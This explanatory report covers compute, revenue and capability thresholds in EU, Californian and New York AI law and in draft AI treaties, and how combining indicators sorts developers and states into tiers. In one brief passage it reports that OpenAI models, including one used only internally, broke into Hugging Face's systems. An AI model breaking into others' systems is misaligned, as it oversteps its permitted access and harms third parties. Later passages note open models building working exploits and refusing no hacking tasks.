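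The change matters because spending rises with training compute, while revenue can lag far behind both. In another example from the Commission's guidelines, reported by PPC Land, a developer used 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 57 million hours and cost about $114 million, assuming $2 an hour. Almost any developer above the compute threshold would therefore also have met the original spending condition. The revenue condition excludes developers that pay for training with investors' money and have not yet sold much.

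In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not cancel either law, since a president cannot repeal a state statute. That would take federal legislation or a court ruling.

### Three developers under the rules

The three developers below show how much the second condition matters. AI companies rarely publish their training compute, so most of the figures are assumptions. The large laboratory resembles OpenAI, which had revenue of more than $10 billion in 2025 and has very probably passed 10^26 FLOP. The small model uses the same training compute as the H100 example in the guidelines.

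| | Large US laboratory | Low-revenue laboratory | Rich firm with a small model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million | $50 billion |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU: Commission designation | Not needed | Not needed | Possible but disputed |
| California: lighter duties | Yes | Yes | No |
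| California: heavier duties | Yes | No | No |
| New York: original version | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York: as amended | Yes | No | No |

The EU and California differ most clearly in how they treat the low-revenue laboratory. Its model's training compute is 20 times the EU threshold and twice California's, but California's heavier duties don't apply because the laboratory's revenue is too low.

California's law doesn't cover the rich firm, however many people use its model. In the EU, the model is about 15 times too small for the presumption, but the Commission could consider designating it if it had, say, 50 million users. Röttger and colleagues' argument would support designation, but Hacker and colleagues' reading of the definition would probably rule it out.

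The two laws also set different compute thresholds, a difference separate from how they combine criteria. The EU presumption applies above 10^25 FLOP and California's law above 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two, so on that model alone, Meta would be covered by the EU presumption but not by California's law, despite revenue of well over $100 billion.

The EU result for the low-revenue laboratory is less certain if the laboratory has not released its model. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may apply to models that a company uses only internally. The question became urgent after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI found that a model it used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. In California, the law covers a developer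 as soon as it starts training a large enough model, but the developer must issue a transparency report only when it deploys such a model.

### Should low revenue be an exemption?

The main objection to California's rule is that a developer's low revenue does not make its model safer. A laboratory could raise a few hundred million dollars, train a model as dangerous as OpenAI's and still avoid the heavier duties. Röttger and colleagues reject revenue as a test even for deciding which companies must report their user numbers, because small providers may serve many people.

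Revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford to comply. Hacker and colleagues accept company size as a legitimate condition for imposing duties, since it can spare small firms a disproportionate burden, provided that legislators do not mistake it for a measure of risk. That distinction also explains why California did not use an any-of rule. If either compute or revenue were enough, the law would cover every company with revenue above $500 million, including supermarkets that had never trained a model.

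But a company that can spend over $100 million on one training run can presumably afford to write a safety framework. The revenue condition also takes effect late, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A laboratory that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding the duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. The law would probably not count the revenue of an investor that does not control the laboratory.

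In the EU, a company's size affects its maximum fine, not its classification. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, so the maximum fine starts to rise at roughly the size where California's heavier duties begin. A smaller company has the same duties but a lower maximum fine. California could similarly extend its heavier duties to every developer above 10^26 operations and set lower penalties for small ones. Those duties would then apply to a dangerous model even if its developer had little revenue.

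## Drafts of an AI treaty and the dispute over combining indicators

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI, and it does not sort states by capability. Its provisions on risk cover AI systems in general. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), governments that signed it took on no duties aimed at general-purpose models.

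Researchers have drafted stricter agreements with numerical triggers, but nearly all of the triggers apply to training runs or groups of chips. None of the drafts and proposals below gives a rule for combining several indicators of a state's capability, and no 2026 draft is known to do so. The drafts and proposals still show how drafters combine triggers, and the dispute over whether compute is enough would arise again in any treaty that measured states' capability.

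### Three limits on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, wants governments to stop work on artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty for this purpose. It has three limits on training compute:

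| Type of run | Compute | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any run below these limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |

The ban is an any-of rule because a run is illegal if it crosses either of the first two limits. Scher and colleagues added the second limit because the weights of many older models are already public, and governments can stop large changes to those models even though they cannot stop people from using them. A run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would therefore be illegal on a model that predates the treaty, but a developer could use the same amount of compute to train a new model under monitoring.

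Permission follows an all-of rule. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. Either government can therefore block a run. The treaty's technical body can also grant an override in the developer's favour, authorising larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

The definitions apply to each run and do not specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. Twenty further runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay within the limit for further training but would total 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve every run and could presumably stop the series, but they would be relying on their own judgement.

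### Chip clusters

The draft also obliges governments to move large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. A group is large if it has more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips need only share a site, have fast enough links or work together on a task to count as one group.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, measured only computing capacity. Scher and colleagues say the memory condition is meant to prevent illegal training spread across many small clusters. It makes a big difference for some chips, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the 2023 export rules and which has modest processing power but 96 gigabytes of memory. The limit on H20s kept outside monitored facilities was 107 under the earlier version and is 13 under the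 later one.

The limits on chips and on training support each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a model that should have been monitored, but would find it hard to train one that the treaty bans.

### How far apart the other proposals are

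*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals. Four of the eight focus on verification and leave the threshold open. The numerical thresholds in the other four all concern training compute, processing speed or the number of chips.

Two of the drafts, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, ban training above 10^27 FLOP and also limit processing speed, to 10^19 operations per second in Miotti's draft and 10^20 in Aguirre's. At Miotti's limit, a computing site would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit does most to enforce the training ban. At Aguirre's limit, a site could get there in less than four months, so the treaty would depend much more on inspectors checking individual training runs.

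Proposals that use the same indicator can still set very different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals to regulate training above thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

### A filter followed by an audit

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty of their own that classifies models in two stages. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, and any model above it would have to pass audits during its development. Auditors would also examine the developer's security and management. The rule for pausing a model is roughly:

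compute above the threshold AND an unacceptable risk found by the institutes

The institutes could add other metrics to the first stage, but the proposal has no rule for combining them with compute.

The burden of proof in the second stage is also unclear. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but also that governments should pause a model if the institutes determine that its risk is unacceptable. If the tests were inconclusive, as today's tests might well usually be, the first standard would stop the model and the second would let it continue.

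### Proposals that do sort states

A few proposals classify states, but by their conduct or political weight. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import large numbers of advanced chips if it committed to certain safeguards and an international agency found that it complied. This is an all-of rule with two conditions, neither of which measures capability. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar plan by Robert Trager and others, in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

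The MIRI draft gives special powers to the United States and China by name. They form the Executive Council, and each can veto decisions of the technical body. Scher and colleagues expect negotiations to decide who else joins. In the earlier version, the council had 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Naming the leading powers avoids argument about indicators, but the draft has no built-in way to update the list when another state catches up.

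Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes one compute limit for all signatories and considers what they should do if a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match them. He reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a treaty that classified states once a year could miss such a change for most of the year.

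The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators. For at least one indicator, the grades run from S down to D, and their criteria mix all-of conditions with at-least-one conditions. But the report measures how well prepared governments are to manage AI risks, and it warns against reading the results as a ranking. A country could do well in it without training any large models, or badly while leading the world in AI.

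### Why drafters rely on compute

Most of these drafters, including Scher and colleagues, would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly. But Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict what a model can do before training, and that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Developers can estimate compute in advance, so a government can refuse permission before training begins. Belfield makes the same argument and adds that thieves may steal a model before anyone has tested it.

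MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that inspectors can check compute from outside by monitoring chips. Training costs also rise with compute, so a threshold mostly affects developers who can afford to comply. A training run at 10^24 FLOP, though, costs only around a million dollars.

The timing argument is strong for a treaty that licenses training runs and weaker for one that sorts states into tiers. To place a state in a tier, inspectors could examine the models it already has instead of predicting the abilities of a model that nobody has trained. But the tier would set the state's duties for the coming years, and the state's best existing model would be an imperfect guide to its next one, especially if the state had just finished a large data centre.

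### What compute misses

Better algorithms are the main problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today. After a little over four years, a training run at the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained today at the ban threshold of 10^24. A single invention can cut the requirement faster, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by a factor of about seven.

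One reply is to keep lowering the threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree. Scholefield and colleagues report that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

But lower thresholds are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. A centre with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a hotel from above, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. If small clusters become dangerous, inspectors may be unable to check compliance with a threshold low enough to cover them.

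Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. They admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. By proposing it, they also concede that a limit on compute would not work for long by itself. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. If so, how many of them a state has would be a useful second indicator for a treaty with tiers, because it relates to the part of capability that chip counts miss.

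A second gap is that a limit on training runs does not cover compute used after training, and a model can perform better if it spends more computation on each answer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on the use of models would have to be more invasive. Tiers can address the gap more simply by using a state's installed computing power, which includes the chips that run models as well as those that train them. This measure therefore covers heavy use better than the size of the largest training run does.

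Installed computing power is also hard to assign to states. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. A treaty would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the United States or the host country.

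### Adding tests of capability

The California report on frontier AI advises against using training compute alone, and most respondents in an Oxford survey on thresholds also opposed it. Neither position settles whether a second indicator should be an alternative to compute or an additional requirement.

According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler doubt that adding the usual indicators to compute would help much. A model's architecture is hard to quantify, and there is no standard way to measure the quality of its training data. Parameters are easy to count, but their number rises with compute, so it adds little new information.

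Test results add new information, but the tests are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a question's wording can change a model's score considerably, and that the UK's AI safety institute does not consider its own tests able to certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes may still be harmless. A model may know a lot of biology, for example, without being able to help a beginner build a weapon.

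In the terms of this reference, such a test has high sensitivity and a high false-positive rate. Suppose a compute threshold catches 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and a test catches 95% and 40%. If their errors are independent, combining them gives these results:

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute alone | 80% | 10% |
| Test alone | 95% | 40% |
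| Both required | 76% | 4% |
| Either is enough | 99% | 46% |

Scholefield and colleagues' treaty resembles the third row. Auditing only the models above the compute threshold removes most of the false alarms, but it misses any dangerous model that used little compute. If efficient training is the main worry, the test has to be an alternative to the compute threshold, so that either is enough on its own. That rule would catch many harmless models unless the tests improve.

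Under MIRI's treaty, the technical body may instead test new models to update the compute thresholds (*Summary*, 2026), so a worrying result could lower the limit for everyone's later runs. The rule stays simple, and developers can tell in advance whether a run is within the limit. This approach suits a tiered treaty fairly well, since inspectors could test a few models from each state and use the results to adjust a common threshold. Its weakness is that one state with unusually efficient methods could force a lower limit on everyone else.

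### Several thresholds, each sufficient

The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several thresholds, and crossing any one of them would be enough. This is the most direct way to deal with efficient training, because a developer that stays below the compute threshold can still cross another. It also makes the rule harder to avoid, as the chip export controls showed.

An any-of rule increases false positives, from 10% to 27% in the earlier example of three independent indicators. Drafters can offset this by setting each threshold higher. To bring the combined rate back to 10%, each indicator may flag only about 3.5% of the harmless candidates. Even if this cut each indicator's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the three together would still catch about 94% of the dangerous candidates, compared with 80% for a single indicator at its original threshold. The advantage shrinks if the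 indicators tend to miss the same candidates.

A few remaining errors are tolerable if crossing a threshold only means that a government must file a report or admit auditors, but much less so if it means a ban on training. The MIRI draft has separate thresholds for monitoring and for bans. A treaty could likewise vary its combination rule, using any-of for reporting and something stricter for the heaviest duties.

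### Who chooses the weights?

Watson proposes a weighted framework instead. Weighting takes account of how far a candidate is above or below each threshold, and lets drafters treat some factors as more important than others. But there is no agreed basis for choosing the weights. Even equal weights are a choice, and in the Basel score they did not produce equal influence.

An invented state shows how much can depend on this. It has 160% of the threshold for computing power and 60% of the threshold for the tested capability of its best model. If computing power has weight w and capability has the rest, its score is:

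160w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 100w

The state reaches a cut-off of 100 if w is at least 0.4. A government that wanted it in the top tier would argue for a weight of 0.5, and the state itself would argue for 0.3. Neither could prove the other wrong, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to estimate the right weight from. The statistical weighting that Hobbhahn and colleagues used for benchmark results would not settle this, because the factor that varies most is not necessarily the most dangerous.

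However, negotiators may not need exact weights. If they agree only that computing power matters at least as much as tested capability, w is at least 0.5, which is enough to put the state in the tier. Finke takes a similar approach to judging the conditions for relaxing a treaty. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, without putting numbers on them. A treaty body could likewise compute each state's score for every set of weights consistent with an agreed ranking. It would then need to argue only about the states whose classification changed from one set to another. If there were many of those, the parties would have to bargain over the weights again, but they would know which states each choice would put in the tier.

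## Four rules applied to the same six states

Six invented states show how differently the main combination rules can treat the same data. They are candidates for the top tier of an AI treaty, and all the figures are illustrative. The treaty has three thresholds:

- 100,000 installed advanced AI chips
- a largest training run of 10^26 FLOP
- 60 points out of 100 on an agreed capability test, taken by the best model that developers in the state have trained

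The fourth rule averages shares, as the Basel score for banks does. For each of the three measures, it divides a state's value by the total for all six states, then it averages the state's three shares. A state enters the tier if its average share is at least 10%. A missing result counts as zero, and State E has not reported a test result.

| State | Chips | Largest run (FLOP) | Test | Any-of | Two-of-three | All-of | Average share |
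| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2,000,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 85 | In | In | In | 54.7%, in |
| B | 300,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 45 | In | Out | Out | 10.2%, in |
| C | 40,000 | 4 × 10^25 | 70 | In | Out | Out | 10.2%, in |
| D | 90,000 | 9 × 10^25 | 58 | Out | Out | Out | 11.3%, in |
| E | 150,000 | 2 × 10^26 | None | In | In | Undecided | 9.7%, out |
| F | 30,000 | 10^24 | 30 | Out | Out | Out | 3.9%, out |

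### Why the lists differ

The rules agree only on A, which meets every threshold, and on F, which is far below all of them. B has three times the required chips but weak models, as a country might if it mostly rents its data centres to foreign companies. C has little hardware but a good model. B and C each meet only one threshold, so the any-of rule includes them and the two-of-three rule excludes them.

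State E meets both thresholds for which it has reported figures. It therefore satisfies the two-of-three rule whatever its test result, but the all-of rule cannot classify it without that result.

The average share puts D in the tier although D meets no threshold. D has 3.4% of the chips, 10.5% of the training compute and 20.1% of the test points, for an average of 11.3%. Test scores vary much less than hardware. A has 67 times as many chips as F but less than three times its test score. The test therefore accounts for more than half of the total for B, C and D, even though its weight is a third.

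The list changes if each value is expressed as a percentage of its threshold, as in the opening section, before averaging. D and C stay out with averages of 92 and 66. B enters with 135, and E enters with 117 even if its missing result counts as zero. D's earlier place in the tier therefore comes from the use of shares, not from averaging itself.

### When a state withholds a result

Suppose E now reports the test score it had withheld, which is 75. Its average share rises to 16.5%, and it enters the tier. The total number of test points also rises, which lowers every other state's share. B falls to 9.1%, C to 8.5% and D to just under 10%, so all three leave the tier.

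E would qualify with a score of just 3 out of 100, which would bring its average share up to 10%. E's score also affects D, which stays in if E scores 72 but leaves if E scores 73.

Missing data cause less trouble under a counting rule. If a state is known to meet y thresholds and has m missing results, a k-of-n rule includes it when y is at least k and excludes it when y + m is less than k. The missing results matter only between those two cases. E has met two thresholds and has one result missing, so it is undecided only when k is 3. If B had withheld its test result, it would be undecided under the two-of-three rule.

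The treaty needs a rule about missing data for the undecided cases and for any composite score. Domínguez-Torreiro (2019), in *Step 3 (Part II): Missing data*, a training course from the European Commission's research centre, lists three treatments: weighting, deletion and imputation (filling the gap with an estimate). *Quality of Composite Indicators* warns that no imputation method is best in general. The table shows how some of the options affect E.

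| Treatment of E's missing result | E under all-of | E's average share | States in the tier by share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as zero | Out | 9.7% | A, B, C, D |
| Ignore the test for E | In | 14.5% | A, B, C, D, E |
| Use the mean of the other five, 57.6 | Out | 15.2% | A, D, E |
| Estimate it from E's training run, about 72 | In | 16.3% | A, D, E |
| Assume the maximum, 100 | In | 18.2% | A, E |

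Ignoring the test gives a state a reason to withhold its highest figure, although it seems fair to E. C, for example, could cut its average share from 10.2% to 3.1% by refusing the test.

The estimate of 72 comes from a straight line fitted to the other five states' test scores, plotted against the logarithm of their largest training runs. The line is off by up to 11 points for those five, so a true score below 60 is quite possible. A more serious problem is that both the mean and the estimate depend on the assumption that the score is missing for reasons unrelated to its value. That assumption fails if a government decides whether to publish after seeing its score, and statisticians then call the data "not missing at random".

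If the treaty assumes the maximum for a missing test result, E gains nothing by withholding one, since no real result could place it higher. But under an any-of rule, a country with no chips and no models, and so nothing to test, would also enter the top tier. The treaty could avoid this by assuming the maximum only for states that meet at least one other threshold, which would keep out a country without an AI industry. E would still enter under every counting rule, but a state with 150,000 chips can presumably afford to run a test.

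### How much worse a miss must be

The best rule cannot be determined from the six states, because nobody has said which of them truly belong in the tier. The opening section's error rates of 80% sensitivity and 10% false positives, with independent errors, can help. If one candidate in ten truly belongs, 100 of 1,000 candidates belong and 900 do not.

| Rule | Missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 |
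| --- | --- | --- |
| Any-of | 0.8 | 243.9 |
| Two-of-three | 10.4 | 25.2 |
| All-of | 48.8 | 0.9 |

Moving from two-of-three to any-of prevents 9.6 misses and adds 218.7 false alarms. This lowers the expected harm only if a miss is more than about 23 times (218.7 / 9.6) as harmful as a false alarm. Moving from two-of-three to all-of adds 38.4 misses and removes 24.3 false alarms, which lowers the expected harm only if a miss is less than about 0.6 times (24.3 / 38.4) as harmful as a false alarm. Between those two ratios, two-of-three has the lowest expected harm of the three rules.

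A ratio below 0.6 would mean that wrongly including a state does more harm than overlooking a dangerous one. That is hard to believe of a treaty written to control dangerous AI, unless a wrongly included state might leave and take others with it. A ratio above 23 is plausible if a false alarm leads only to some paperwork, but less so if it brings foreign inspectors into harmless data centres.

The break-even points depend heavily on the share of candidates that belong in the tier. If half of them do, any-of beats two-of-three once a miss is 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one in fifty does, or about four of the UN's 193 members, a miss has to be 124 times as bad. All-of is then the better choice when a miss is less than 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 0.6 times. Most states have so little AI hardware that they would almost never cause a false alarm, so drafters should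 count only plausible candidates when they estimate this share.

Measuring also costs money. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* subtracts the cost of each medical test from its benefit. Doing the same for a treaty would further weaken the case for any-of when few states belong in the tier, because any-of then needs the most measurements.

### When the indicators err together

Any-of and two-of-three disagree only about candidates that meet exactly one threshold. With independent errors, 9.6% of the states that belong and 24.3% of the others are in that position. The break-even is therefore:

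(0.9 × 24.3%) / (0.1 × 9.6%) = 22.8

The all-of and two-of-three rules give different results for states that meet exactly two thresholds, and the corresponding shares are 38.4% and 2.7%. Correlation matters to the extent that it changes these percentages.

The next table compares several patterns. Under "shared errors", all three indicators give the same reading half the time and err independently otherwise, so the correlation between any two of them is 0.5.

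| Pattern of errors | Any-of beats two-of-three if a miss costs more than | All-of beats two-of-three if a miss costs less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 23 false alarms | 0.6 |
| Shared errors among all states | 23 | 0.6 |
| Shared errors only among states that belong | 46 | 1.3 |
| Shared errors only among the others | 11 | 0.3 |
| Some states easier to catch than others | 8 | 3.1 |

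If errors are shared equally in both groups, the break-even points stay the same, but the rules disagree about half as many states, so the choice between them matters half as much. If only the states that belong in the tier have shared errors, perhaps because a secretive government hides its chips, training runs and test results together, the any-of rule prevents fewer misses and becomes harder to justify.

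The last row also has a correlation of 0.5, but here it arises because each state has its own chance of meeting a threshold, drawn from a beta distribution. Each state's three indicators then err independently. The range in which two-of-three has the lowest loss shrinks from 0.6–23 to 3.1–8. The correlation alone is therefore not enough to choose a rule, because patterns with the same correlation can have very different break-even points.

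The break-even depends on how strongly indicators correlate among states that belong and among those that do not, which nobody has measured for national AI capability. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 AI benchmarks, but benchmarks compare models, not states. Good indicators also correlate across all candidates simply because they all respond to capability. In the example with independent errors, two indicators still have a correlation of 0.31 across all candidates.

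### Does C belong in the tier?

C passes the capability test with a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the compute threshold. Whether this is realistic depends on how closely compute and capability are correlated.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and uses a regression to divide differences in benchmark scores among training compute, progress shared by the whole field, advantages of particular developers, and everything else. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier but only 32% of the differences across all models.

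Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark results 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th percentile. The study excludes reasoning models, which spend extra computation on each answer, and it relies on estimates of compute for some closed models.

C's position looks quite ordinary given these results. Mertens and colleagues find that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. If the treaty's test behaved like their benchmark, cutting a run from 10^26 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP would lower a score of 60 to about 52. A more efficient developer could easily make up the difference.

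The gaps are even larger among more recent models. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 are effectively tied in Epoch AI's capability index, at 148.2 and 147.4. Grok's estimated training compute is 86 times Kimi's (5 × 10^26 versus 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP), though Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative. Kimi came out about six and a half months later, so general progress explains part of the gap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even the fastest of these rates explains less than a tenfold difference over that period.

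Compute is thus good for identifying a leader like A but poor for ranking B, C and D. A two-of-three rule has the same weakness because two of its three indicators measure compute. A state with enough chips and one very large training run qualifies regardless of what its models can do, while a state with excellent models and little hardware does not. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* suggests that thresholds based on compute and evaluation results together could improve on the present ones.

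### Different rules for different duties

The cost calculation supports a split like the one suggested in the previous section. An any-of rule would decide which states join a light tier, whose members only report on their chips, training runs and tests, and a two-of-three rule would decide which join a heavy tier with inspections and limits. A, B, C and E would report, and A and E would also face inspections and limits.

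With independent errors, 343 of 1,000 candidates would report, including 244 that did not need to. The heavy tier would miss 10.4 of the 100 states that belong in it, but 9.6 of those would still report under the light tier. With errors shared among all states, the heavy tier would miss 15.2, and only 4.8 of those would report. Correlation therefore makes the light tier less effective at catching states that the heavy tier misses, even where it leaves the break-even points unchanged.

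A reporting tier is also circular. The treaty body needs D's figures to know that D meets no threshold, but D has to report them only if it meets one. D says it has 90,000 chips, and it would enter the light tier with 100,000. The treaty body would need at least one indicator that it can check from outside, such as chip sales. The test result is the hardest of the three to obtain that way.

The heavy tier's main weakness is B. At the rate in the European Commission's H100 example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 57 million chip-hours. If all 300,000 of B's chips could work on one run, B would reach the threshold in about eight days. A two-of-three rule would place B in the heavy tier only after the model existed.

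Counting the run a state *could* carry out does not easily solve this. Even F's 30,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 79 days, so all six states would meet the threshold if runs were limited to three months. If the threshold were raised to about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 chips can perform in three months, a state would meet it only if it also met the chip count, and vice versa, so the two-of-three rule would depend on chips alone.

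An override handles B more directly. The treaty could put any state with 250,000 chips in the heavy tier, whatever its other figures. Doctors use a similar rule, which *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls "believe the extreme". They base the diagnosis on the first test if its result is clear, and order a second test only if it is indeterminate.

Suppose 30% of the states that belong in the tier reach such an extreme level on any given indicator, and only 0.5% of the others do. Adding overrides to the two-of-three rule then raises the share of states correctly included from 89.6% to 93.2%, and the false-positive rate from 2.8% to 4.0%. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 23 times for the any-of rule.

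But an override lets one number decide a state's tier. If a clerk records D's 90,000 chips as 900,000, D enters the heavy tier, whereas under a plain two-of-three rule the error would not change its tier. B could also manipulate the number by moving 60,000 chips to a data centre in a neighbouring country, which would lower its count to 240,000. The treaty could require a second source before an override took effect and count chips by owner as well as by location, though both measures would lead to disputes.

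A composite score is safest when it sets the size of duties within the heavy tier and cannot move a state out of it. For example, A and E could split the cost of inspections, each paying its average share of their combined chips, training compute and test points. If E reports a test score of 75, it pays 27%. If E withholds the result and the treaty counts it as zero, E pays only 12%. A missing result should therefore count as 100 here, which would raise E's share to 30%.

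The weights would still be contentious, because E would pay 7% if only chips counted and 47% if only the test did. But the dispute would be about money, and E would have the same inspectors whatever the outcome.

### A model the state did not train

All of these designs assume that a state's capability comes from its own chips and developers. A state can also download an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the parameters for anyone to run. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the top open models are around one terabyte in size. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored is sixteen H100 chips, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so such a model would fit.

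Suppose F downloads a model that scores 70 on the test. Its chip count and largest training run stay the same. If the test covers only models trained in the state, F's score also stays at 30, and no rule detects the change. If the test covers any model the state can run, F passes, but so does every other state with a modest cluster. All six would then meet the test threshold, which has the following effect:

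| Rule | Before the download | If every state can run a model scoring 70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any-of | A, B, C, E | All six |
| Two-of-three | A, E | A, B, E |
| All-of | A, with E undecided | A, E |

When every state meets one of the three indicators, that indicator no longer separates them. A two-of-three rule then becomes an any-of rule over the other two, and an all-of rule in effect requires only those two.

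Adding the original developer's compute to F's total would not help much, because Kimi K2.5's training run was about one seventeenth of the 10^26 threshold. F could also improve the model after downloading it. Ansari lists four known ways to reach frontier capabilities without crossing a training threshold: further training a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more computation when running it. He finds that current compute rules impose duties on training but not on running a model.

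How serious this is depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores on a general index on 3 December 2026. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days. Laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private.

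Other measurements give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. A treaty should therefore keep its test questions secret, or its tests will overstate some models' abilities.

For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that the open model GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

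By all of these estimates, anyone with a modest cluster could probably meet a test threshold set at the level of today's best models in less than a year. The treaty body would have to raise the threshold at least annually, or define it as a margin above the best open model. With a moving threshold, the test would again identify states that can do something others cannot. But C would leave the tier as soon as someone published a model better than its own, even though C's model had become no safer.

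Chip counts do better, because the number of chips limits how many copies of a model a state can run. At 16 chips per copy, F could run 1,875 copies at once and A could run 125,000. This difference matters if the danger comes from scale, such as using thousands of copies to automate AI research, but much less when one copy is enough. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. No chip threshold for states could be low enough to cover that.

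Open models may also have weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in one evaluation, and notes that a laboratory cannot enforce safeguards once people have the weights.

For dangers of this kind, the treaty would have to regulate the publication of models as well as the capability of states. It could require any state in the light tier to test a model before a developer there publishes the weights. The test would have to come first because Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. An any-of rule suits this duty because C, whose model is good enough to be worth downloading, is in the light tier but not the heavy one. The duty would fail if even one capable state stayed outside the treaty and let its developers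 publish freely.
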